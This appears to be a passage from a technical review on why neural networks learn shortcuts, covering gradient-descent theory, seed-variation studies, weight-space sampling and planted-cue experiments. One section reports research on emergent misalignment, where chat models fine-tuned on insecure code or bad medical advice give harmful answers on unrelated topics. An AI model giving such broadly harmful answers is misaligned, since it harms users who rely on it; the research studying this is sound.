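Once the majority examples have large margins, they contribute little to the gradient, while the minority examples, which the detector gets wrong, contribute at nearly full strength. The spurious weight stops rising after about 40 steps. The minority margins turn positive somewhere between steps 200 and 250, and from then on every training example is classified correctly.

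### Where the weights end up

The spurious weight levels off at ln(19)/6, or 0.49, instead of returning to zero, where 19 is the number of majority examples for each minority example. The core weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose the army later works in light so strong that the spurious feature is ±30 instead of ±3. After a million steps, the detector would still miss a tank in that sunshine, because 10.7 − 30 × 0.49 is negative. It would need about 57 million steps to classify the tank correctly.

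Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a general theorem about this long run for linear classifiers, like the detector, that can get every training label right with some setting of the weights. Under the logistic loss, from any starting point and with a small enough learning rate, the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles on the maximum-margin rule. This is the direction that makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible for weights of a given length. Again, an example contributes less to the gradient as its margin grows, so the examples with the smallest margins eventually supply nearly all of it.

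If the training set has no minority examples, the weights tend to the direction (1, 3). With weights of length one, that direction gives every training example a margin of √10, about 3.2, while the core feature alone gives a margin of 1. This rule is wrong on every minority example, because 1 − 3 × 3 is negative. If the training set contains even one minority example, the maximum-margin rule is the core feature alone, and the weights tend to it whether the minority share is 5% or one in a million.

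The share of minority examples does affect how long gradient descent takes. With one minority example in a million, the detector would need about 30 million steps to get even the ordinary minority examples right. According to Soudry and colleagues, the distance from the limiting direction typically shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps, while the loss shrinks as 1/t, so the loss can be practically zero long before the direction has settled. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analysed the same kind of two-feature example and showed that the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the core feature's also decays as 1/ln t, multiplied by a factor that grows with the strength of the correlation.

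### Why the limit itself can keep the shortcut

One minority example is enough for the two-weight detector, but that detector's core feature is unrealistically clean, a single number that is always +1 or −1. In a photograph, the core feature is spread over many numbers, and some tanks are harder to recognise than others. One minority example may then not be enough, and the shortcut may persist even when training is long and the data are not perfectly correlated.

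Nagarajan and colleagues measured the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, using only the core features of handwritten digits. These weights grew with the training set, probably because larger sets contain more hard cases. The maximum-margin rule is the one that achieves this margin with the smallest weights, and a classifier can make its weights smaller by also using the spurious feature. That feature handles the majority examples, so the classifier needs the core features only for the few minority examples.

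They bounded the weight that the maximum-margin rule gives the spurious feature. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority examples alone, divided by the size needed to fit the whole training set, using only core features in both cases. If the spurious feature is ±1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1, in the informal version of the theorem. For r = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the feature on a new example lowers the margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. When r is close to 1, the upper bound is close to zero and the feature does little harm.

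Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found another way that gradient descent can approach the wrong rule, even with a clean core feature. Their inputs have a core feature of ±1, a spurious feature of ±10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, and it reached 100% accuracy on them with a loss of around 10⁻⁹, so training hadn't got stuck. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

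The classifier had used the cue for the majority and the random numbers for the minority. Its weights on the random numbers can be set by adding up the minority examples' random numbers, each with the sign of its example's label. The margins of the minority examples then grow in proportion to how many random numbers there are, while the disturbance to every other example grows only with the square root. Puli and colleagues prove that, with enough random numbers and few enough minority examples, this mixture needs smaller weights than any rule relying mainly on the core feature. In the terms used for the tank detector, the mixture is a shortcut for most of the photographs and overfitting for the rest. The theorem covers models with fewer weights than examples, so this can happen even in a network without spare capacity.

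Puli and colleagues also prove that if a classifier in this example must give every training example the same margin, and there are fewer weights than examples, only the core feature gets any weight. The training data are the same in both cases, so the failure comes from the preference for large minimum margins. The advice to include some minority examples is therefore incomplete, because the number needed depends on how easily the model can fit them without using the core feature.

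### Gradient starvation

A cue can also keep a network from learning a useful feature that it would otherwise have learned. In the two-weight detector without minority examples, the core weight would grow roughly as ln t if the core feature were the only input. Adding the cue of strength 3 cuts that growth to a tenth, because the detector soon uses the cue to classify examples confidently, and confidently classified examples contribute little to the gradient. For a cue of strength s, the fraction is 1/(1 + s²), so a cue of strength 10 would leave the core weight with about 1% of its normal growth.

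Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) called this *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where they used the term for frequent features slowing down the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation*. Under their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified setting with two classes, two slightly coupled features of unequal strength, and the cross-entropy loss with a small penalty on large weights.

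The theorem compares finished networks and doesn't follow the gradient during training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues never explicitly show the gradients diminishing from step to step. One can calculate both effects in the two-weight detector, but for a deep network the step-by-step account is still an interpretation of the theorem.

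Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the idea with two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units drew a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly left a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network then separated them by the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

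They also borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero loss by learning to follow the arrows. They see the harm as its failure to learn chess as well. The book contains plenty of information about the game, but once the network follows the arrows, no loss remains to drive further learning. A network that had learned both could still play without the arrows.

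Starvation can help when the dominant feature is also the one that still works after training, because starving the weaker features keeps the network from fitting accidental details. Depending on the data, the same mechanism could have kept Dietterich's insect classifier from learning the insects' shapes or kept another classifier from learning the bubbles.

### A network that must build its core feature

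In the linear examples, the model receives its core feature directly as an input. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a case in which the network has to construct that feature. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number by itself gives any information about the label. The third number is the cue, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random.

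The network has two layers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a "ReLU"). The second layer computes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Both layers start with small random weights and train together by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss. Every step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network can't memorise them.

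The cue has an advantage from the start, for the same reason as in the two-weight detector. The label times the cue averages 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 if λ is 10%, while the label times either of the two numbers that determine it averages zero. A local search therefore has a clear slope to follow towards the cue and almost none towards XOR.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide the training into phases:

- **Alignment.** In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the neuron's weight in the second layer. Before that, some neurons count the cue in the wrong direction.
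- **Exponential growth.** The weights on the cue then grow by a roughly constant proportion at each step. The XOR weights can grow at a similar proportional rate, but from a contribution smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the sign of the network's output matches the cue on almost all inputs.
- **Suppression.** For most of the training, the majority examples have large positive margins and the minority examples have equally large negative ones. The cue's growth slows down because the majority examples are already right. The growth of the XOR weights slows down much more, by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the majority margin rises.

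LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after this training, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority as d grows. Margalit Glasgow had shown in 2024 that, without a cue, such a network learns XOR from a number of examples only slightly more than proportional to d. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network gets at least about that many and still follows the cue. Too little data therefore doesn't explain the failure, because the same training procedure would have found the intended rule if the cue had been absent.

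However, it requires a nearly perfect correlation. The minority share λ must be much smaller than 1/ln d, so it must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Only the suppression phase needs this assumption. The earlier phases, in which the network comes to depend on the cue, also occur with a fixed minority share.

When the minority share λ is fixed, the misclassified minority examples eventually weaken the cue as much as the majority examples strengthen it. In an idealised version with one neuron, the cue stops growing when the margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), about 2.2 for λ = 10%. The XOR weight then keeps growing at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ) and finally overtakes the cue. This rate is 0.40 for λ = 10%, 0.09 for 1%, and 0.014 for 0.1%. Simulations of the full network with 100 inputs broadly agree. When the minority share was large enough, several neurons learned XOR at around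 step 500, while others kept following the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary, and there is still no proof for the full network.

### Does the randomness of small batches help?

Li and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random batches. They model training as a game in which each example is a player. A player can adjust the weights of either a part of the network that detects the shortcut or a part that detects the core feature, and its payoff is how much this reduces its loss. In this model, gradient descent on the whole training set mainly trains the shortcut part, whereas stochastic gradient descent mainly trains the core part.

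This result is compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, which also uses random batches but requires them to be much larger than d. Batches that large average out most of the randomness that drives Li and colleagues' result. Li and colleagues' theorem is still weak support for using small batches as a cure, because it assumes that separate shortcut and core parts have already formed, which is a large part of what a network would need to learn, and because it uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. In their experiments on coloured digits, networks trained with smaller batches did rely less on colour.

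### A compression account

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, study how the rule a network learns depends on the amount of data, without tracking the network's weights. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to adopt simple rules before, or instead of, complex ones. They model training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. That description has two parts, the bits needed to state a rule and the bits needed to correct the rule's uncertainty about each label. The first part has a fixed length for a given rule, and the second grows in proportion to the number of examples.

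Suppose that "cloud" takes 50 bits to state and "tank" takes 2,000. If the weather agrees with the label in 95% of the photographs, "cloud" needs another 0.29 bits per photograph on average, while "tank" needs none. "Cloud" therefore gives the shorter description for up to about 6,800 photographs, and "tank" does beyond that. If the weather agrees in 99% of the photographs, the switch comes at about 24,000. If it always agrees, "cloud" remains shorter for any number of photographs, which is why ten thousand more pictures of tanks under cloud did not help in the eight-input case.

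More data can also favour an unreliable rule when the core feature leaves some uncertainty about the labels and a complicated cue removes it. Marty and colleagues built a benchmark with both situations, in which the network classifies handwritten digits as below 5 or not. Each image belongs to one of two environments, and the environment determines which colour goes with which label.

In the version with an easy shortcut, the digit's shape always gives the right label and the colour agrees with it 75% of the time. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. In the other version, 15% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape predicts the label only 85% of the time. Colour is useless by itself because its relation to the label reverses between the two environments, which are equally common. But a strip of pixels at the edge of each image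 shows one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorises all 100 patterns can identify the environment and combine it with the colour to predict every label, including the wrong ones. Networks trained on an intermediate number of images relied on shape, but with enough data they relied on the patterns instead.

More data favours a complex core feature if that feature predicts the labels better than the cue does, and a complex cue if the cue predicts them better, for example because it also predicts the labelling mistakes. When more data favours the cue, a designer could get a more robust classifier by using a smaller data set, but would need to know the size at which the classifier switches to the cue.

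Across the variants of the benchmark, the predicted and observed sizes at which the networks switched correlated at 0.976. That is impressive, but the prediction relies on measurements of trained networks. To estimate the bits needed to state a rule, the team trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and measured how quickly they learned it, so "simple" means quick to learn for this kind of network. Under the theory, the speed of learning each feature separately, together with how well it predicts the labels, is enough to forecast which one the networks will use when both are present. The real networks switched gradually, however, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch. The calculation doesn't involve gradients, so it would apply equally to a method that sampled weights at random, provided that method favored short descriptions in the same way.

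### What large networks do differently

Several of these theorems treat a network as linear in its weights. The usual justification is the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for extremely wide networks in which training hardly changes the features the network computes and mainly changes how it combines them. Pezeshki and colleagues rely on this approximation, as do Fazla and Hashemi. But large networks in practice do learn new features, which is much of the reason for using them. LaBonte and Muthukumar avoid the approximation, but only for two-layer networks on one artificial task.

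Most large networks also use a different optimiser, Adam or a relative of it, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam on a small data set for two million passes, and it settled on a different direction from that of the maximum-margin rule. Their theorem extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer once the pattern of active neurons has stopped changing.

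Most of the theorems also assume one core feature and one cue, often as separate inputs. A photograph has many overlapping cues, and a network has to extract the tank and the weather from the same pixels. Large networks also don't usually learn a new task from small random weights. Many are first pretrained on a huge and varied collection, which may already have taught them the core feature. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the complex rule easier to state, so that a network needs fewer examples to switch to it from a simple shortcut, but they tested only small networks starting from random weights.

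The results about early training are probably the least affected by these differences. The two-weight detector, the wide-network approximation and the two-layer XOR network all learn a strong, simple cue first, even when it doesn't correlate perfectly with the label. Whether a network later corrects itself is much less certain, because it depends on how many minority examples the network gets, how easily it can memorise them, and how long it trains.

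## Repeated training and random sampling: is the search to blame?

When a classifier learns an unintended rule, the cause could be gradient descent, the search method that the theorems follow step by step. Or the unintended rule could be the most common one among all the weight settings that fit the examples, so that almost any search method would lead to it. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations in two ways. Some train the same model many times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Others draw weights at random, without using gradients, until a network fits the examples.

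### The same training with different seeds

A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its random choices, including a network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with a different seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out pictures, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. The team also tested them on artificially damaged versions of the same pictures. On heavily pixelated ones, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the undamaged pictures barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones, so picking the best copy on a held-out set would not have picked the most robust one.

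The copies differed much less under other changes. The standard deviation was 0.3 points on artificially brightened pictures and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many classifiers that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which one it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which a cue predicts the training labels better than any rule that ignores it. Every well-trained copy should then have the same flaw.

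Training with different seeds doesn't always reveal a tie, however. When tanks and clouds always appear together in the training examples, the two-weight detector learns to follow the weather from any starting point, so fifty copies would agree with each other and all be wrong about tanks in sunshine.

The team found the same pattern in a medical system. They fine-tuned ten copies of a network, already trained on other pictures, to classify diabetic eye disease from images of retinas. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, but a statistical test suggested that the extra variation wasn't just noise (p = 0.007).

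### The HANS test

The best-known experiment of this kind used natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on MNLI, a standard training set for this task. All the copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples.

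A classifier can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The HANS test contains pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for example, doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, as in the example, they scored between 0% and 66%. Guessing would give 50%, and the copies averaged 19%, so most were relying heavily on word overlap. On pairs whose answer depended on the passive voice, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", no copy got more than 4% right. The seed therefore affected how much a copy relied on the shortcut in some constructions, but every copy relied on it in others. This shared reliance could come from the training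 data, the architecture, the pretrained weights or gradient descent, which were the same for all the copies.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss has many local minima that the search is about equally likely to reach. Later work supports part of this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins (regions of low loss with higher loss between them). D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS result and found that the pretraining seed also matters.

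Some variation between runs comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT's base and large versions on another language task. The base version's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated figure with unlimited test examples was only 0.21. For the large version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between the trained models. A range from 0% to 66% on HANS is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test examples.

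### Repetitions on newer models

BERT is tiny by current standards. Few teams have repeated these experiments on much larger models because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes, fine-tuning a large model many times is expensive. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks and reports considerable variation in accuracy on several tasks, but these are ordinary test scores.

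In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) varied the random seed from the start of pretraining. They trained 278 small language models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The final test mixed the two groups.

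The models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, the median model correctly answered 89% of held-out questions of the familiar kind. On the mixed questions, scores ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed.

Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. Training two poor models to match the internal activations of a good one raised their scores on mixed questions to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs didn't help. So two models can give nearly the same answers during pretraining and still learn different things from the same examples later.

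They also found differences between seeds in real language models, using ten publicly available versions each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The models had to combine two facts they had learned separately about invented people, cities and countries. Scores ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller model and from 30% to 54% for the larger one. The larger model has 410 million weights, only slightly more than the 340 million in BERT's large version. Yang and Park say they don't know whether the effect persists at greater scale.

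These experiments show that the training data and architecture together don't always determine which rule a classifier learns. They can't show how common each rule is among all the weight settings that fit the training examples, because every run used gradient descent.

### Drawing networks at random

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) fitted networks to training examples without gradient descent. Their "guess and check" procedure draws every weight at random, tests the network on the training examples, and repeats until a network gets them all right. Chiang and colleagues found that, when there were few training examples, these networks did about as well on test data as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

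They explained this with the *volume hypothesis*. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. According to the hypothesis, among the points that fit the training examples, those that generalise well take up much more of the space than those that generalise badly. Gradient descent would then find networks that generalise well mainly because they are much more common among those that fit.

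Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the equal scores to the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used for gradient descent. In one comparison, they used each method to find 2,000 networks that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% on test images, while guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed.

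Large starting weights produce confident answers, so training nearly stops as soon as the network classifies all the training images correctly, before the margins have grown. The scale of the weights doesn't affect random sampling, because multiplying all the weights in one layer of these networks by the same positive number doesn't change the network's classifications. With 16 examples, then, gradient descent was finding unusually good networks among those that fit the training images.

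Sampling is feasible only for very small training sets. Random guessing between two classes labels 16 images correctly once in 65,536 tries, and 32 images once in about 4.3 billion. Sampling is infeasible for a real language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the odds of drawing a network that behaves like the trained Pythia-31M at one in a number with 360 million zeros.

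Physicists have ways of estimating such odds without relying on random draws to succeed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, treated a network as a physical system in which each weight is a particle, and estimated how much of the space of possible weights corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. In the version published in 2026, they report almost the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result: the most common kind of low-loss network generally did better on test data than the networks reached by gradient descent, especially when the networks were narrow.

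### Does more data close the gap?

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) suggests that both results could be right because the experiments used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, and Yang and colleagues used far more. Pakman and colleagues tested training sets across this range, with 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes.

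To make counting possible, they allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. Their smallest network has about 76,000 weights, so there are 2 to the power 76,000 possible networks. They wanted to know how many of these have each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy, and estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics:

1. Start from some network and flip a few of its weights, typically between three and nine.
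2. Move to the new network for certain if its combination of accuracies seems rarer than the current one. If the new combination seems, say, four times as common, move with a probability of one quarter.
3. Raise the estimated count for whichever combination the walk is now in, which discourages it from returning there.
4. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, repeat the process with smaller adjustments.

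When the visits even out, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues then found the most common test accuracy among the networks that fit every training image. Random sampling of those networks would almost certainly give this accuracy. The longest calculation took nearly four weeks. These are the results for the smallest network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

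| Training images | MNIST: random | MNIST: gradient descent | Gap | Fashion: random | Fashion: gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The team compared three architectures on both collections, with full gradient descent and with small batches, for a total of twelve comparisons. The gap shrank in all twelve between 30 and 300 images, but in only eight between 300 and 600. Gradient descent was still ahead in all twelve at 600 images.

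The gap shrinks partly because it is measured in percentage points, which leaves less room for a difference as both methods improve. With 30 MNIST images, random sampling made about 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent, and with 600 it made about 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio did fall, from about 1.7 to 1.4. The proposed reconciliation is plausible, but random sampling doesn't catch up in any of these experiments, and networks with two-valued weights may not behave like ordinary ones.

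Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, offer an explanation for the effect of data. They trained networks on 1%, 10% and all of MNIST and compared them using only the smallest training set. All the networks fit that set, and those trained on more data generalised far better. But the better networks occupied much less volume, so a search using the small set would be unlikely to find them. Adding data shrank almost all the volumes, and those of the poor solutions shrank faster.

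Theory also supports the volume hypothesis under some conditions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis fails for some networks that are wide compared with their depth and holds for some that are deep compared with their width. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove that a randomly drawn network that fits the data will generalise, given enough examples, if a much smaller network could also produce the labels. A small network fits inside a large one in very many ways, because many surplus weights can vary without much effect on the output. Functions that need only a small network therefore take up more of the space of possible weights. The number of examples required grows with the large network's width, so the theorem is consistent with the hypothesis failing for very wide networks.

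### Which concept would random sampling choose?

All of these sampling experiments measure accuracy on ordinary test images, and Madhow and Wang's theorem bounds errors on the training distribution. Neither can show whether random sampling would pick "tank" or "cloud", since both rules would score perfectly on such images. Pakman and colleagues point out that "generalizing well" depends on later inputs as well as the training set. If the test included tanks in sunshine, the region of good networks in weight space could look very different.

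Suppose the two-weight detector's training set has no minority examples, the weather feature is three times as strong as the tank feature, and we draw the direction of the two weights uniformly from a circle. Half of all directions fit the training examples, but only about 20% of those also classify minority examples correctly. About four times in five, random sampling would therefore choose a rule that fails on tanks in sunshine. Gradient descent would do so every time. The search makes the failure more likely here, but most directions that fit the training examples already follow the shortcut. The share of fitting directions that also classify minority examples correctly would be 50% if the two features were equally strong, and about 6% if the weather feature were ten times as strong.

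If the training set contains even one minority example, every direction that fits the training set classifies all minority examples correctly. Random sampling would find such a direction in about ten draws on average. Gradient descent also finds one, though slowly if minority examples are very rare.

Madhow and Wang's mechanism could also favour shortcuts in larger networks. If detecting clouds takes a smaller network than detecting tanks, there should be more ways to build a cloud detector into a large network than a tank detector. None of these studies counted networks by their accuracy on a shifted distribution, although the Wang–Landau method seems to allow it.

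### Broad and narrow rules in language models

Researchers have compared two rules that both fit a language model's fine-tuning data but differ outside it. In *emergent misalignment*, a chat model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The rule "give bad medical advice" would have fitted the medical examples as well as the rule "give harmful answers" does.

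Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn the narrow rule if training also penalises changes to its answers on other subjects. But the broad solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. It had a lower training loss for a given size of change to the model, and its loss rose less when they disturbed it with random noise.

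The stability measure resembles Scherlis and Belrose's method of estimating volume, which moves away from a trained network in random directions until its behaviour changes. The broad rule may therefore take up more of the space around the pretrained weights, in which case gradient descent isn't the only reason training arrives at it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes an attempt to avoid the broad rule by changing the search. None of the 29 learning schedules tried on one model and data set achieved both a similar or lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. All of them used gradient-based training, so the result is only weak evidence about the space itself.

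The data also affects how broad the broad rule is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far various questions were from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. The farther away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. Examples written as code also caused 52.5% less misalignment, on average, than examples with the same content written as requests for advice.

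The internal change also differed between data sets. In one model, the directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). There may be no single broad solution, so a comparison made with one data set may not hold for another.

Even the length of the answers can affect the result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect disappeared when the experimenters made the good and bad answers the same length.

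## Experiments with planted cues

Experimenters can test whether a network has learned to detect tanks or clouds by creating the coincidence themselves. They add a cue that predicts the label to the training data and leave the intended feature in place, so either rule fits. After training, they break the link between the cue and the label and measure how far accuracy falls.

Researchers can test whether a network relies on a planted cue by giving each test example a random cue. If the two classes are equally common, a network that uses only the cue then gets about 50% right, while one that uses only the intended feature does as well as before. If researchers instead give every test example the cue for the wrong class, a network that uses only the cue gets 0%. They should also train a network without the cue, because one that couldn't learn the intended feature even without the cue would fail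 these tests too.

### An easy half and a hard half

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images that each combined a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10, one above the other. Images in the first class always showed a 0 and a car, and those in the second a 1 and a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly. Their accuracy fell to chance when the team swapped in random digits, but their outputs hardly changed when it swapped in random photographs. One of the networks, GoogLeNet, got 95.4% right when trained on the photographs alone, so it could tell the cars from the trucks.

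These networks could ignore the photographs without losing any training accuracy, because the digits always indicated the correct class. The team therefore also tested a cue that was less reliable than the intended features. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes, except in 10% of the examples, where that number carried no information, so a network using only that number could be at most 95% accurate. Any one of the other 49 numbers was enough to classify every example, but the two classes alternated along it in seven bands, so a network needed six thresholds to use it.

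The networks got about 95% of new examples right, but only 50% when the team randomised the first number. The same kinds of network reached 100% when trained without that number. The cue therefore lowered accuracy even on the training distribution, and a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings didn't help. The networks trained with the cue got more than 98% of their training examples right, presumably by memorising most of those they couldn't classify from the first number. This resembles the mix of shortcut learning and overfitting that Puli and colleagues analysed.

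*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the digit test to ten classes, pairing each digit with one kind of photograph. On the test images, the network's answers matched the digit about 99% of the time. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) partly disagrees, using a spectral analysis, which ranks a network's components by importance, to find that networks trained on the two-class task are generally sensitive to the photographs. Both findings could be right if the networks hold some information about the photograph that doesn't normally affect their answers.

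### Texture, shape and colour

Conflicting cues can also reveal a preference that nobody planted. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a computer to give pictured objects the texture of something else, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

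Texture is a useful cue on ImageNet. A network that could only use patches nine pixels wide still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the test pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The team then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, this network classified by shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the data.

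In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with labels that two of these three features predicted perfectly. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could read each feature from the networks' internal activations. Colour was easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. The less readable of the two predictive features sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training, although it predicted every label.

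This doesn't directly contradict the ImageNet result. The drawings had different statistics from photographs, and the two teams measured different things. Hermann and Lampinen mention earlier work that found shape easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet network. Such a network could contain plenty of information about shape and still classify by texture.

### Ease against reliability

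Hermann and Lampinen also tested an easy cue against a harder but more reliable feature. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. A linear rule could extract the easy feature from the first half, while the hard feature in the second half required XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's match rate between 50% and 100%. At 50%, the network relied on the hard feature. By 80%, it relied more on the easy one, although the hard feature still matched the label more often.

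Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) named the two quantities in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, a core feature and a cue both contributed to 100 input numbers, and the team made the cue more available by scaling up its contribution. Neither feature was always right, so even the best possible classifier would make some use of the cue. The team therefore compared each network with that classifier.

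When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied too heavily on the more available one. With the cue's contribution 64 times as large as the core feature's, they relied too heavily on the cue even when it was right only 85% of the time. The bias grew with the number of layers and was small in purely linear networks. The two-weight tank detector is also linear and starts by following the larger feature, but it could fit its training examples perfectly in many ways. These data are noisier and have one best linear combination of the features, which a linear classifier can approach if it trains for long enough.

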